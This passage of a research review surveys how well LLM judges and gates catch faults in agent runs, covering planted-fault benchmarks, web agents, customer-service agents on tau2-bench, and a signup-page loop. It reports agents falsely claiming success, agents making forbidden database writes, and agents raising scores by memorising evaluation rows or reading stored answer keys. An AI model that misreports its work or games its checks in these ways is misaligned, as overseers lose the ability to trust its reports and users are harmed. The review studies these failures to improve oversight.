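In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted faults in this harder kind of material, using runs from research agents that search for sources and write long reports with citations. These tasks have no single correct report and no fixed procedure. A language model rewrote one step of a run or one passage of a report and left the surrounding text unchanged. Two annotators then checked that the fault was in the edited version and not in the original.

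The result was 472 pairs with 17 types of fault. The 140 reasoning faults include invented evidence, omitted evidence, shallow reflection and repetitive searches. The 132 tool-use faults include wrong tools, corrupted search terms and claims that the cited source does not support. The 200 report faults include missing topics, false citations and incoherence. Some are subtle, such as swapping two citation numbers or changing "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound.

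A judge scored the two versions separately and passed the test only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows six of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
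| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest figure in each column is the best that any of the 14 judges achieved. These numbers are low partly because ties count as failures. The judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 on a few broad qualities, so the two versions could easily get the same score. Qwen3-32B's 0% on reasoning most likely means that it nearly always gave ties, since a judge that picked a winner at random would be right about half the time. A tie shows that the fault did not lower the score, but not that the judge preferred the faulty version. Some ties are defensible. For example, one planted fault is "admit" in place of "admits", and few human readers would lower a report's rating for that.

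Wang and colleagues also compared holistic judging, in which the judge scores a whole run or report, with judging one step or passage at a time. The second method was more accurate for all four models they tested, with or without a detailed scoring guide. With the guide, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning faults and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning faults and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports.

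Part of this gain comes from an easier task. The step-level judge received the altered step or its original, along with the earlier steps, so it did not have to find the fault in a long run. A judge in a live loop would have to score every step, and this comparison does not measure how many sound steps it would mark down. Whole-run judging was better for some faults that depend on context, such as shallow reflection and drifting off topic.

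### Faults that give themselves away

A planted fault can leave traces that a natural one would not, and a judge may use them to find the fault without understanding what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces in benchmarks that test whether a judge can identify the step or agent that caused a failure. The set they studied in most detail has 311 runs in which an agent plays a text game about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps and one error, which the benchmark's creators planted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step.

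Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by the words in it. It does not use the task description or compare steps, so it cannot detect whether a claim contradicts something the agent saw earlier. It still picked the planted error in all 311 runs, none of which came from a task it had trained on. Given the whole run, GPT-4.1 was right in 58.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. The classifier may have succeeded because the error steps state their mistakes plainly, or because their wording carries traces of the added instruction. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

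An even simpler clue is that the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs, because the benchmark's software recorded no reasoning after resuming the run. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time.

Judges can learn this clue. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7% on tasks outside their training data. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after the error without changing the error itself, the fine-tuned judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

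The judges without such training usually missed the error even when the agent announced it. In 53 runs the planted error was a loop. The agent's reasoning at the error step opens with the words "Repetitive loop" in 46 of these runs, and in the other seven the agent writes that there are no prior actions to repeat. GPT-4.1 located the error in 8 of the 53 runs (15%) and in 175 of the 257 other runs with reasoning at the error step (68%). Claude Sonnet 5 located it in 10 (19%) and 168 (65%), respectively.

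Xu and Gao did not test why. One possible reason is that a loop extends over many steps, so a judge could sensibly blame a different step from the one in the label. Capable judges can get a label wrong even when it is easy to predict from a few words. But a judge could also use those words to score well without understanding the fault. To find out whether a particular judge did so, researchers have to move or remove the words and see whether its accuracy changes.

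Paired discrimination does not protect against this, because the trace is present in the faulty run and absent from its parent. The support desk has such a trace in 75 of its faulty runs, where the agent refunds the full price but its reply still states the smaller authorised amount. The real agent in Mohammadi's test always stated the amount it had refunded. A judge that reads the steps can therefore notice the mismatch instead of the broken rule. The judge did not always depend on this clue, since it also caught all 25 skipped eligibility checks, where the amounts matched.

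Another benchmark in the audit, AFTraj, mixes 108 planted failures with 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current turn each found the right turn in 50.3% of cases. The classifier was right on 65.7% of planted failures and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%, so a different mix would have put one clearly ahead. But every coding failure in the set is planted and most natural failures come from tasks with tools, so the type of task may explain part of the difference between planted and natural failures. Among the tool tasks alone, the gap between the classifier's accuracy on planted and natural failures shrank from 46 points to about 13, and the data are compatible with no gap.

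### Faults that nobody planted

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on natural errors, using 443 runs in which agents had reached a plausible but wrong result. Human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that step in 41.1% of runs and GPT-5 in 32.7%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, with five commercial models averaging 11.6% and the best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reaching 19.4%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

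Reading one step at a time also helped here. When GPT-5 received the run step by step and stopped at the first suspected error, its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, though it used more than three times as many tokens. This is better evidence for step-level judging than the comparison by Wang and colleagues, because the judge had to find the faulty step itself. However, GPT-5 did not get better at deciding whether a run was faulty.

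These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four of the 13 models they tested fully agreed about whether and where it went wrong. The ground truth is also less certain than with planted faults, because the annotators chose the same step only 77.9% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

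## Judges of finished runs, checked against experts and databases

Researchers who study ordinary runs usually don't know where a fault lies, so they ask the judge whether the agent completed the task. They then compare the judge's answer with an expert's assessment of the run or with the state of the database after it.

### Web agents and the experts who checked them

*AgentRewardBench*, from April 2025, was an early large test of this kind. It contains 1,302 runs in which agents based on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used websites to shop, post on forums, read maps or manage IT requests. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether each run had succeeded. A second expert also labelled a subset of the runs, and the two labels matched for 89.3% of them.

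The team compared 12 judges against these labels and mainly reported precision, the share of runs a judge passed that had succeeded. The best judge, GPT-4o given a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs. The weakest judge had a precision of 52.5%.

These figures are low partly because most runs failed. On the three largest of the five task sets, the experts found success rates that average about 27%. If that holds for the whole collection, the best judge falsely accepted only about 13% of the failed runs. However, precision matters most to a developer who trains an agent on accepted runs, because three in ten of the training examples would be failed runs.

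The researchers also read a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four types. In one, the agent's own reasoning misleads the judge, as with the search filter that the agent never applied. In another, the agent misreads the page. When a user asked for the product in the second row and second column, the agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, a claim that a judge without screenshots cannot check.

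The judge also missed details of the request. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal but stopped before buying it, and the judge wrote that it had "identified and purchased" the product. This fits the strict definition of evaluator hallucination, because the record contains no purchase. The fourth type involves misused actions. One agent found the driving time a user had asked for but reported the task as impossible, and the judge passed that run too.

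Many web benchmarks use fixed rules instead of a judge for their official scores. These rules had higher precision (83.8%) but passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park" and marked the answer wrong.

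The two methods therefore tend to err in opposite directions, as the success rates on WebArena, one of the five task sets, illustrate.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The judge overstated Llama 3.3's success rate by 5 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19, so subtracting the same amount from every agent's rate would not correct the ranking.

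Judges did much worse at detecting unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. GPT-4o mini, reading the text of the final page, caught 70.8% of the runs that the experts had flagged, but 93% of the runs it flagged were false positives. Side effects were rare, which lowers precision, as it did at MagicSchool.

### Later results and what their percentages measure

Later figures look better, but they measure different things. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) developed WebJudge, a judge for tasks on live websites. It first lists the requirements in the user's request. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant. Finally, it decides whether the run succeeded, using the request, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions. The researchers left out the agent's closing message because they had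 found it often contains invented claims.

WebJudge agreed with human annotators on about 85% of runs. Agreement counts correctly rejected runs, which precision leaves out, so this figure can't be compared with a precision of 70%.

WebJudge's success rates were, on average, within 3.8 percentage points of the human figures. The gap can be small even when a judge makes many mistakes, because false acceptances and false rejections offset each other. A judge that wrongly passes 9 runs in 100 and wrongly fails 6 is wrong about 15 runs, yet overstates the success rate by only 3 points. A small gap may be good enough for comparing agents, but it doesn't show that the verdict on any one run is reliable.

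The more recent *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that six judges, from small open models to GPT-5.4, all converge on 77–82% on hard tasks when they have no reference answer. It calls this a ceiling that more capable judges cannot overcome. However, the study did not measure how often judges are right about finished runs.

The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic office tasks, each with a reference list of tool calls. Five models wrote the calls they would make, and no tool was actually run. A program then compared each model's list with the reference and gave it four scores between 0 and 1, for the choice of tools, the names of the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. A judge marked the same four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1. With *p* for the program's score and *ℓ* for the judge's mark, the published percentage is

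alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |*p* − *ℓ*|).

If the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, the alignment is 75%. A judge that gives full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the judged model's average score from the program. This matters because the instructions told judges without a reference to give full marks by default.

The detailed results suggest that this default had a large effect. On hard tasks, the judges' alignment was 69–73% for the smallest model's calls and 83–85% for Llama 3.3 70B's. For any one of the five models, the six judges' alignment differed by at most 4.3 points. It was between 77% and 82% for all six judges on only two of the models. When Verma and colleagues changed the default mark to 0.5, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models but by at most 1 point for the other three.

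Verma and colleagues conclude that task difficulty is the main cause of the ceiling for capable models. But they made tasks harder by wording the requests more vaguely, without changing the reference answers. A vague request may have several reasonable answers, and the program accepts only one. This could explain some of the disagreement, even though a human annotator agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores on 120 hard tasks.

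### Claims of success that the database contradicts

Customer service agents often tell the user that they have made a booking or paid a refund. Researchers can check these claims against the database, which makes these agents useful for studying false success.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A run passes if the database ends in the expected state, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted the failed runs with two lists of phrases, one for claims of completion, such as "successfully", and one for admissions of failure or handovers to a human. A failed run counted as a false success if its closing message matched only the first list.

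The phrase lists sorted the failed runs into 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Advani also labelled 200 of these runs by hand, and the phrase lists gave the same label for 91.5% of them.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the system, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. But telecom is the only one of the three domains that works this way, and it may differ from the others in other respects. Across models, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. In these runs, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking that it had.

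Advani used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps such as email and payments, to measure false claims of success without relying on particular phrases. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check the result. The agents, which used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a report. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without reporting anything. If all of those count as failures without a false claim, the share falls to about 29%.

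Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Five judges, each with five prompts, scored between 0.458 and 0.640. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, when it did not see the agent's closing message. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's full task specification, and the highest score with it was 0.632.

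The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. They rated failed runs as more complete when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted failure. Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but only slightly, so the language of that message can't fully explain their errors.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.537. This is much weaker evidence, because the test doesn't show whether the judges recognised the failures. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, but it had failed in all 200 runs. It falsely reported success in half of them and reported honestly in the other half. A judge that correctly said "no" to every run with equal confidence would score exactly 0.5.

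### Why a word classifier found more cases

Advani compared the judges with a much simpler method, a classifier that weighs the words and word pairs in a run. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of false and real success. On tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, versions of it had an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85.

When a company can check only a small share of its runs by hand, the number of false successes in that share matters most. The table compares the classifier with the best judge when each flags the most suspicious 5%, 10% or 20% of runs.

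| Share of runs flagged | Found by classifier | Found by judge | Classifier's precision | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% | 55% |

Advani summarises this as four to eight times as many false successes for the same review effort. But the numbers can't all come from the same set of runs. If two methods flag the same number of runs from one set and the first finds five times as many false successes, its precision must also be five times as high. The published figures are consistent only if about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's.

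This puts the judge at a disadvantage, because when 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. The judge's 13% should be compared with that limit. Roughly converted to the classifier's mix of runs, the judge's recall is about 16% and its precision about 11% when it flags 10% of runs. The classifier would still find four to five times as many false successes, so the main conclusion holds, although the published comparison does not properly establish it.

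The classifier probably did better because it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and could learn which words tend to accompany a false claim there, while the judges had to rely on general knowledge of what a completed task looks like. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge's 0.64. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

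The labels came partly from phrases in the closing message, so the classifier might have learned those phrases. Two checks count against this. Hiding the 30 most important trigger words hardly changed the result, and a classifier not given the closing message did almost as well. But the classifier uses only the text and doesn't check the database. In a small test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20–25% of cases.

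### An ordering agent whose gate ignored its judge

A company can have a judge that notices faults and still fail to act on them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent is in commercial use, but the study's conversations came from a program that generates test scenarios in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. Each conversation has five to nine user messages.

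A judge scored every conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. It could also note suspected bugs. A separate gate passed or failed each conversation.

To find what the automatic checks had missed, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls, and recorded a pattern only if the same problem occurred repeatedly. In one batch, the automatic system had caught 2 of the 9 patterns the analyst found (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The "one in five" in the title is a rough estimate that pools patterns across batches.

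But the recall of zero measures the gate, which does not use the judge's scores. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note for 125, and the gate passed all of them. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The scoring guide had no category for such problems, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand tone. Of the four causes of false scores, the main one here is a failure of the software around the judge.

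The defects the judge missed usually involved more than one turn of the conversation. For example, items appeared in the cart without an order, the agent placed orders without a clear confirmation, or it kept trying to hand the customer to a human after the customer had said "never mind". In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To see the danger, a judge has to compare the allergy with the earlier list of items. The judge more often caught faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for each class, only descriptions such as "medium" and "very low".

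The study also does not establish how many of the judge's notes were right. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified, so at least one annotator found a defect in 20% of the conversations. The judge wrote bug notes for 57% of the 220 conversations. If the 80 conversations are similar to the 220, neither annotator would have found a defect in nearly two thirds of the conversations with notes. Some of these notes might describe real defects that both annotators missed, but many could be false alarms, in which case connecting the notes directly to the gate might block a lot of sound conversations.

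### A consistent judge that passed almost everything

A judge can give the same wrong verdict each time it scores a run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 runs from the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench. GPT-4.1 mini judged each run twice from the conversation and the tool calls. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's database score in only 56.2%.

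The judge was so consistent largely because it passed about 96% of all runs, including 929 of the 1,007 that failed according to the database score. A judge that passed every run without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the database score 53.4% of the time.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict. They recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The table uses the labels for the task as a whole, with Im's published estimates converted into the false acceptance and false rejection rates defined earlier.

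| Evaluator | Failed tasks it accepted | Correct tasks it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy document | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% |
| Rule about database changes | 50% | 3% |
| Benchmark's database score | 16% | 20% |

The rule in the fourth row uses no language model. It passes a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it unchanged when the task did not. Someone has to specify whether each task calls for a change, but not what the change should be.

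Im looked closely at forbidden writes, in which an agent changes the database although the policy requires it to refuse. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight reservation that isn't eligible, and the agent cancels it anyway. The conversation ends politely and the judge passes it. The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes in the sample. GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on whether it had the policy document and the complete conversation. The simple rule caught all 11.

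However, the rule's perfect result follows from how forbidden writes were defined. A run counted as one only if the agent made a change where the task called for none, and the rule fails every such run. A fairer test is the 53 runs where the annotators thought the agent had decided wrongly about changing the data. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-4.1 mini caught between 6 and 9, and the database score caught 40. In most of the runs the rule missed, a change was expected but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

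Eleven cases are also too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. A judge that missed all 11 could still have a true detection rate of up to 28% (95% confidence interval), if the cases are independent. They may not be, because Im ran each task 24 times and several of the 11 may come from the same task.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model and a stronger judge, made different errors. It passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes and caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions, but it also rejected 11 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct, while the rule rejected 2. Adding the policy document to its prompt made Sol stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. It then caught all 11 forbidden writes but rejected 40 of the 55 correct runs.

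### Errors in the database score

The database score that Advani and Im use as a reference is also sometimes wrong. In Im's study, it disagreed with the human labels on about 18% of runs, and the annotators thought the agent had succeeded in about a quarter of the runs the score marked as failures. GPT-4.1 mini's 56.2% agreement with this score therefore doesn't measure its accuracy as a judge. Against the human labels, it was right about the task in 58.4% of runs, still barely above the 56.8% that a judge would get by passing every run.

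Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a web page about the predecessor of tau2-bench, reports that 24 of the older benchmark's 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. The developers may have repaired some of these for tau2-bench, so the figure may not apply to it.

Such errors could particularly affect Advani's count of false successes. An agent that completes a task correctly will normally say so. If the database score wrongly marks the run as failed, it looks like a false success, and a judge that passes it appears to have been deceived. Advani's manual check compared the phrase lists with human labels for failed runs, but did not independently test which runs had failed.

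Human labels are also uncertain. Im and the second annotator initially disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 runs and settled these cases in a meeting. They found it hardest to agree on whether the agent had followed the policy. No automatic evaluator did better on that question than a rule that always answers "yes".

### Verdicts on runs and verdicts on steps

These studies are most relevant to judges that decide whether an agent may stop, as in Claude Code, because those judges must also determine whether the whole task is complete. The studies don't provide an error rate for single steps. If a judge passes a failed run of twenty steps, it might have rejected the faulty step when shown that step alone, or it might have accepted all twenty steps when shown them one at a time.

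A verdict on a finished run can also hide an error that the agent corrected. Im's annotators counted a run as complying with the policy if its final state complied, even if the agent had made mistakes along the way. This is sensible for judging outcomes, but it removes the cases that a study of recovery needs.

A few runs in Im's experiment allow judgments of a step to be compared with judgments of the whole run. In some runs, a second judge checked each proposed database change before the agent could make it. In one of these, a retail customer asked for a legitimate change to an order, and the second judge rejected it five times, mostly because it could not find confirmation that the order was still pending. The agent had retrieved the order's status, but this began at character 950 of the tool's reply, and the software passed only the first 800 characters to the judge. After the last rejection,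 the system ended the run. The judge of the finished run read the polite conversation and passed the run, although the order had not been changed.

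## A judge that decides which changes an agent may keep

A gate's mistakes can also cause damage more slowly than in Im's experiment, where false rejections ended the run. Park and Choi measured this slower damage over a series of changes to a web page whose real performance was hidden from both the agent and the judge.

### A signup page with a hidden score

The agent's task is to edit a web app so that more visitors sign up. It can change the landing page, the steps a visitor goes through, and the marketing text. No test can check whether an edit is correct, because many different edits might help.

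The ground truth is a count of simulated signups. After each change, a simulator measures four properties of the app: whether the landing page has a clear call to action (a button or link for signing up), how much data the page loads, how many steps there are, and how long the text is. The simulator combines these properties, using a fixed weight for each, into a probability of signing up and applies it to a fixed group of visitors. It reuses the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count changes only when the page does. The original page gets about 33 signups.

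The agent and the simulator run on separate networks. To prove that the agent could not reach the simulator, Park and Choi put a secret string on the simulator's network and confirmed before each run that the agent could not fetch it. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never found it.

A run has six cycles. In each, the agent proposes a change, which may take several steps, and a gate accepts or rejects it. An accepted change goes live. After a rejection, the software restores the last accepted version and gives the agent the gate's reason.

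Park and Choi compared three gates. The self-claim gate accepts any change the agent has made and justified. The judge gate uses a stronger model than the agent's. This model reads the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the live version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions are to demand evidence and reject by default, and they include a warning that decorative additions, such as "social proof" (testimonials or user numbers), can bloat the page and reduce signups. The simulator gate accepts a change only if the signup count rises.

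### Nine accepted changes, four of them harmful

Each gate controlled three runs, for 18 cycles per gate and 54 in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the count did not rise in 56% of them. The claims are unsurprising, since an agent told to raise signups will rarely submit a change it expects to fail, but they meant that the self-claim gate accepted every change.

Park and Choi call accepting such changes a "progress mirage". Their main measure, the progress-mirage rate, is the share of accepted changes that did not raise the count. The counts of changes in the next two tables are calculated from the paper's published rates.

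| Gate | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted without a gain | Average peak | Average final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 (56%) | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The simulator gate has zero false acceptances by definition, because it accepts only changes that raise the count, and the count also determines whether an acceptance was false. For the same reason, its runs can never end below their peak. The informative results are the judge's error rates and the counts that the runs reached.

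| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signups rose | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Signups did not rise | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 18 |

By the definitions used for the other judges, the false acceptance rate is 40% (4 of 10) and the false rejection rate is 37.5% (3 of 8). The 44% is the share of acceptances that were false. All four false acceptances lowered the count.

One change added a styled banner and a list of benefits. The judge described it as clean and predicted it would make signing up easier, but the heavier page got 23 fewer signups. Another change put a short piece of social proof above the call to action. The judge described this as adding no bloat, but signups fell by 10.

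The judge may have had some ability to tell good changes from bad ones, but 18 cycles are too few to establish it. A judge that accepted nine of these changes at random would pick at least five of the eight improvements about 32% of the time. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its results section describes the judge as discriminating weakly but in the right direction, while its discussion treats the verdicts as effectively independent of whether signups rose.

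Park and Choi tested whether a strong judge could match the simulator by requiring its progress-mirage rate to be within 5 percentage points of the simulator gate's. That gate's rate is always zero, so even one false acceptance among the judge's nine acceptances would have made it fail. The failed test therefore shows that the judge was imperfect, but not that it was useless.

Even a sample this small is unusual. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents that act in the physical world, lists as an open problem how many program changes accepted by a complete loop would later fail an independent check. Park and Choi's figure of four in nine is a rough answer for one simulated web page.

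The share of false acceptances would probably be higher in a longer loop, because fewer proposals can help once an agent has fixed the obvious faults. The original page had such faults, and every run raised the count in its first cycle. If only one proposal in ten raised signups and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 85% of its acceptances would be false.

### Whether the loop recovered

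Park and Choi describe one run cycle by cycle. It used the self-claim gate, so no judge was involved.

| Cycle | Change | Signups |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two early steps | 47 |
| 2 | Wrote a new headline and a clear call to action | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added social proof above the call to action | 98 |
| 5 | Added an email field to the landing page | 97 |
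| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named person | 91 |

The first false acceptance came in cycle 4. The loop did not recover in the two remaining cycles, and the count fell by another 7. It might have recovered later, but the run ended, so the observation is censored.

Nothing in the loop would have prompted a recovery. After a rejection, the software restores the last accepted version, but from cycle 4 onwards that version contained the social proof. The gate's feedback only repeated the agent's claims, so the agent had no information that signups had fallen. Switching to the simulator gate at cycle 5 would have prevented further losses but would not have restored the earlier version, because that gate compares each proposal with the live page, not the best page so far.

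The loop could still have recovered by chance. The agent might have removed the social proof for some other reason, or found an improvement that added more than the 6 signups it had lost. In the second case, signups would have returned to their old level with the harmful addition still in place.

All three runs with the self-claim gate ended below their peak. The run in the table lost 13 signups, so the other two must have lost about 21 each, based on the published averages. With the judge gate, each run accepted at least one harmful change, and the average count fell from a peak of 100.0 to 86.7.

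These averages don't measure how often a loop recovered from a particular false acceptance. A run can fall, climb to a new peak and fall again, recovering from the first fall but not the second. For the self-claim gate, we know only that no run had regained its highest count when it ended. Someone could trace each fall separately in the cycle logs that Park and Choi have released.

Park and Choi also describe a much longer loop at a consumer web service, which ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop judged its own work and accepted any cycle that produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, signups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its write-up counted as a new analysis, so the loop accepted that too. When a separate process began to check real outcomes, the next cycles turned from analysis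 to releasing changes. This was a single deployment with no comparison group, and they present it only as the motivation for their experiment, but it illustrates how an agent can recognise a problem without recovering from it.

### What a false rejection costs

Besides losing the improvement, a false rejection gives the agent a mistaken reason, which may discourage it from trying the same thing again.

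The judge rejected changes that would have added 7, 15 and 16 signups. The last two were rewrites in which it suspected broken links, based on indirect evidence. The paper lists these three "and others", but the rates it reports are consistent with only three false rejections. The total loss may be smaller than the sum of these gains, because the two rewrites may have been attempts at the same improvement and the agent could have made a similar change later.

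On average, runs with the judge gate ended 26 signups below runs with the simulator gate. About half of this gap arose because the judge runs fell from their own peaks, which only false acceptances can cause. The other half arose because those peaks were lower than the simulator runs' peaks. False rejections probably contributed to the lower peaks, but earlier false acceptances may have too, as may chance, since the agent proposed different changes in each run.

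A gate can allow attempts to repair a change that scores badly before discarding it. In Wahi's later system, when a rewritten prompt lowers the pass rate, one model diagnoses the newly failed cases and another tries to repair the rewrite. The software restores the old prompt only after three unsuccessful attempts. It also keeps changes that leave the pass rate the same. Park and Choi's simulator gate rejects such neutral changes, so it would reject a useful code cleanup that had no effect on signups.

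The rejection that lost 7 signups may not have been a mistake. The agent had removed the email verification step, and the judge's stated reason for rejecting the change was that it would only inflate the number of unverified signups. A real company might well agree, but the simulator counts every signup equally. If we count this as a correct rejection, the judge's false rejection rate falls to 2 in 7 (29%) and its false acceptance rate to 4 in 11 (36%). The detailed run above also gained 9 signups by removing a verification step, so part of its rise to 104 may have had little real value.

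Relying on a measured result thus moves the problem from the judge to the measure. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in a loop using data on Quran recitation, one of two coding agents improved its score by memorising the rows used to score it. In Wahi's systems, some agents found stored answer keys and reached a pass rate of 100%, when their true rate was 68%. Park and Choi's isolation prevents an agent from reading the simulator's data, but the agent can still raise the count in unintended ways.

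### A task with visible success criteria

Park and Choi attribute the judge's failure in their main result to a lack of evidence, because nothing the judge could read contained the signup count. To test this explanation, they ran the same gates on a second task in which the files show whether the agent has succeeded. The page must have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The score is the number of requirements met, and the judge receives the list of requirements.

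On this task, the judge accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected the rest. Its progress-mirage rate fell from 44% to 0%, while the self-claim gate's rate was still 50%. In an earlier version of the test, the software had cut off part of the judge's input, and the judge's rate was 17%. That rate fell to zero after the researchers supplied the full text, the judge's earlier verdicts and the differences between versions.

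The second task is also much easier. Most of its useless changes polished a page that already met all five requirements, for example by rewording the text, and a short program could have rejected them. In the main task, useless changes usually did harm but looked like improvements.

Besides the evidence available to the judge, the two tasks differ in whether it knew the scoring rule. It could read the complete files in both. In the main task, it could count the steps and work out the length of the text, but it did not know how much each property affected the score. With the simulator's formula, it could in principle have calculated the answer without seeing any signups. The control therefore shows that a judge does well when it knows exactly what counts and can check it.

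### Evidence or a better judge

Park and Choi conclude from these results that, for open-ended goals in the real world, a better judge is not enough and the evaluator must have access to the outcome. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because it tested only one judge model. The self-claim gate can't serve as a weaker judge for comparison, since it accepts everything. To separate the effect of judge quality from that of access, researchers would need to test several judges of different quality, each with and without access to the outcome.

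Some of the judge's errors also look avoidable. Its instructions warned that social proof and other decorative additions could bloat the page, and it had the files it needed to measure the bloat. It still accepted the heavy banner and the social proof. A more careful judge might have rejected both without seeing the signup count.

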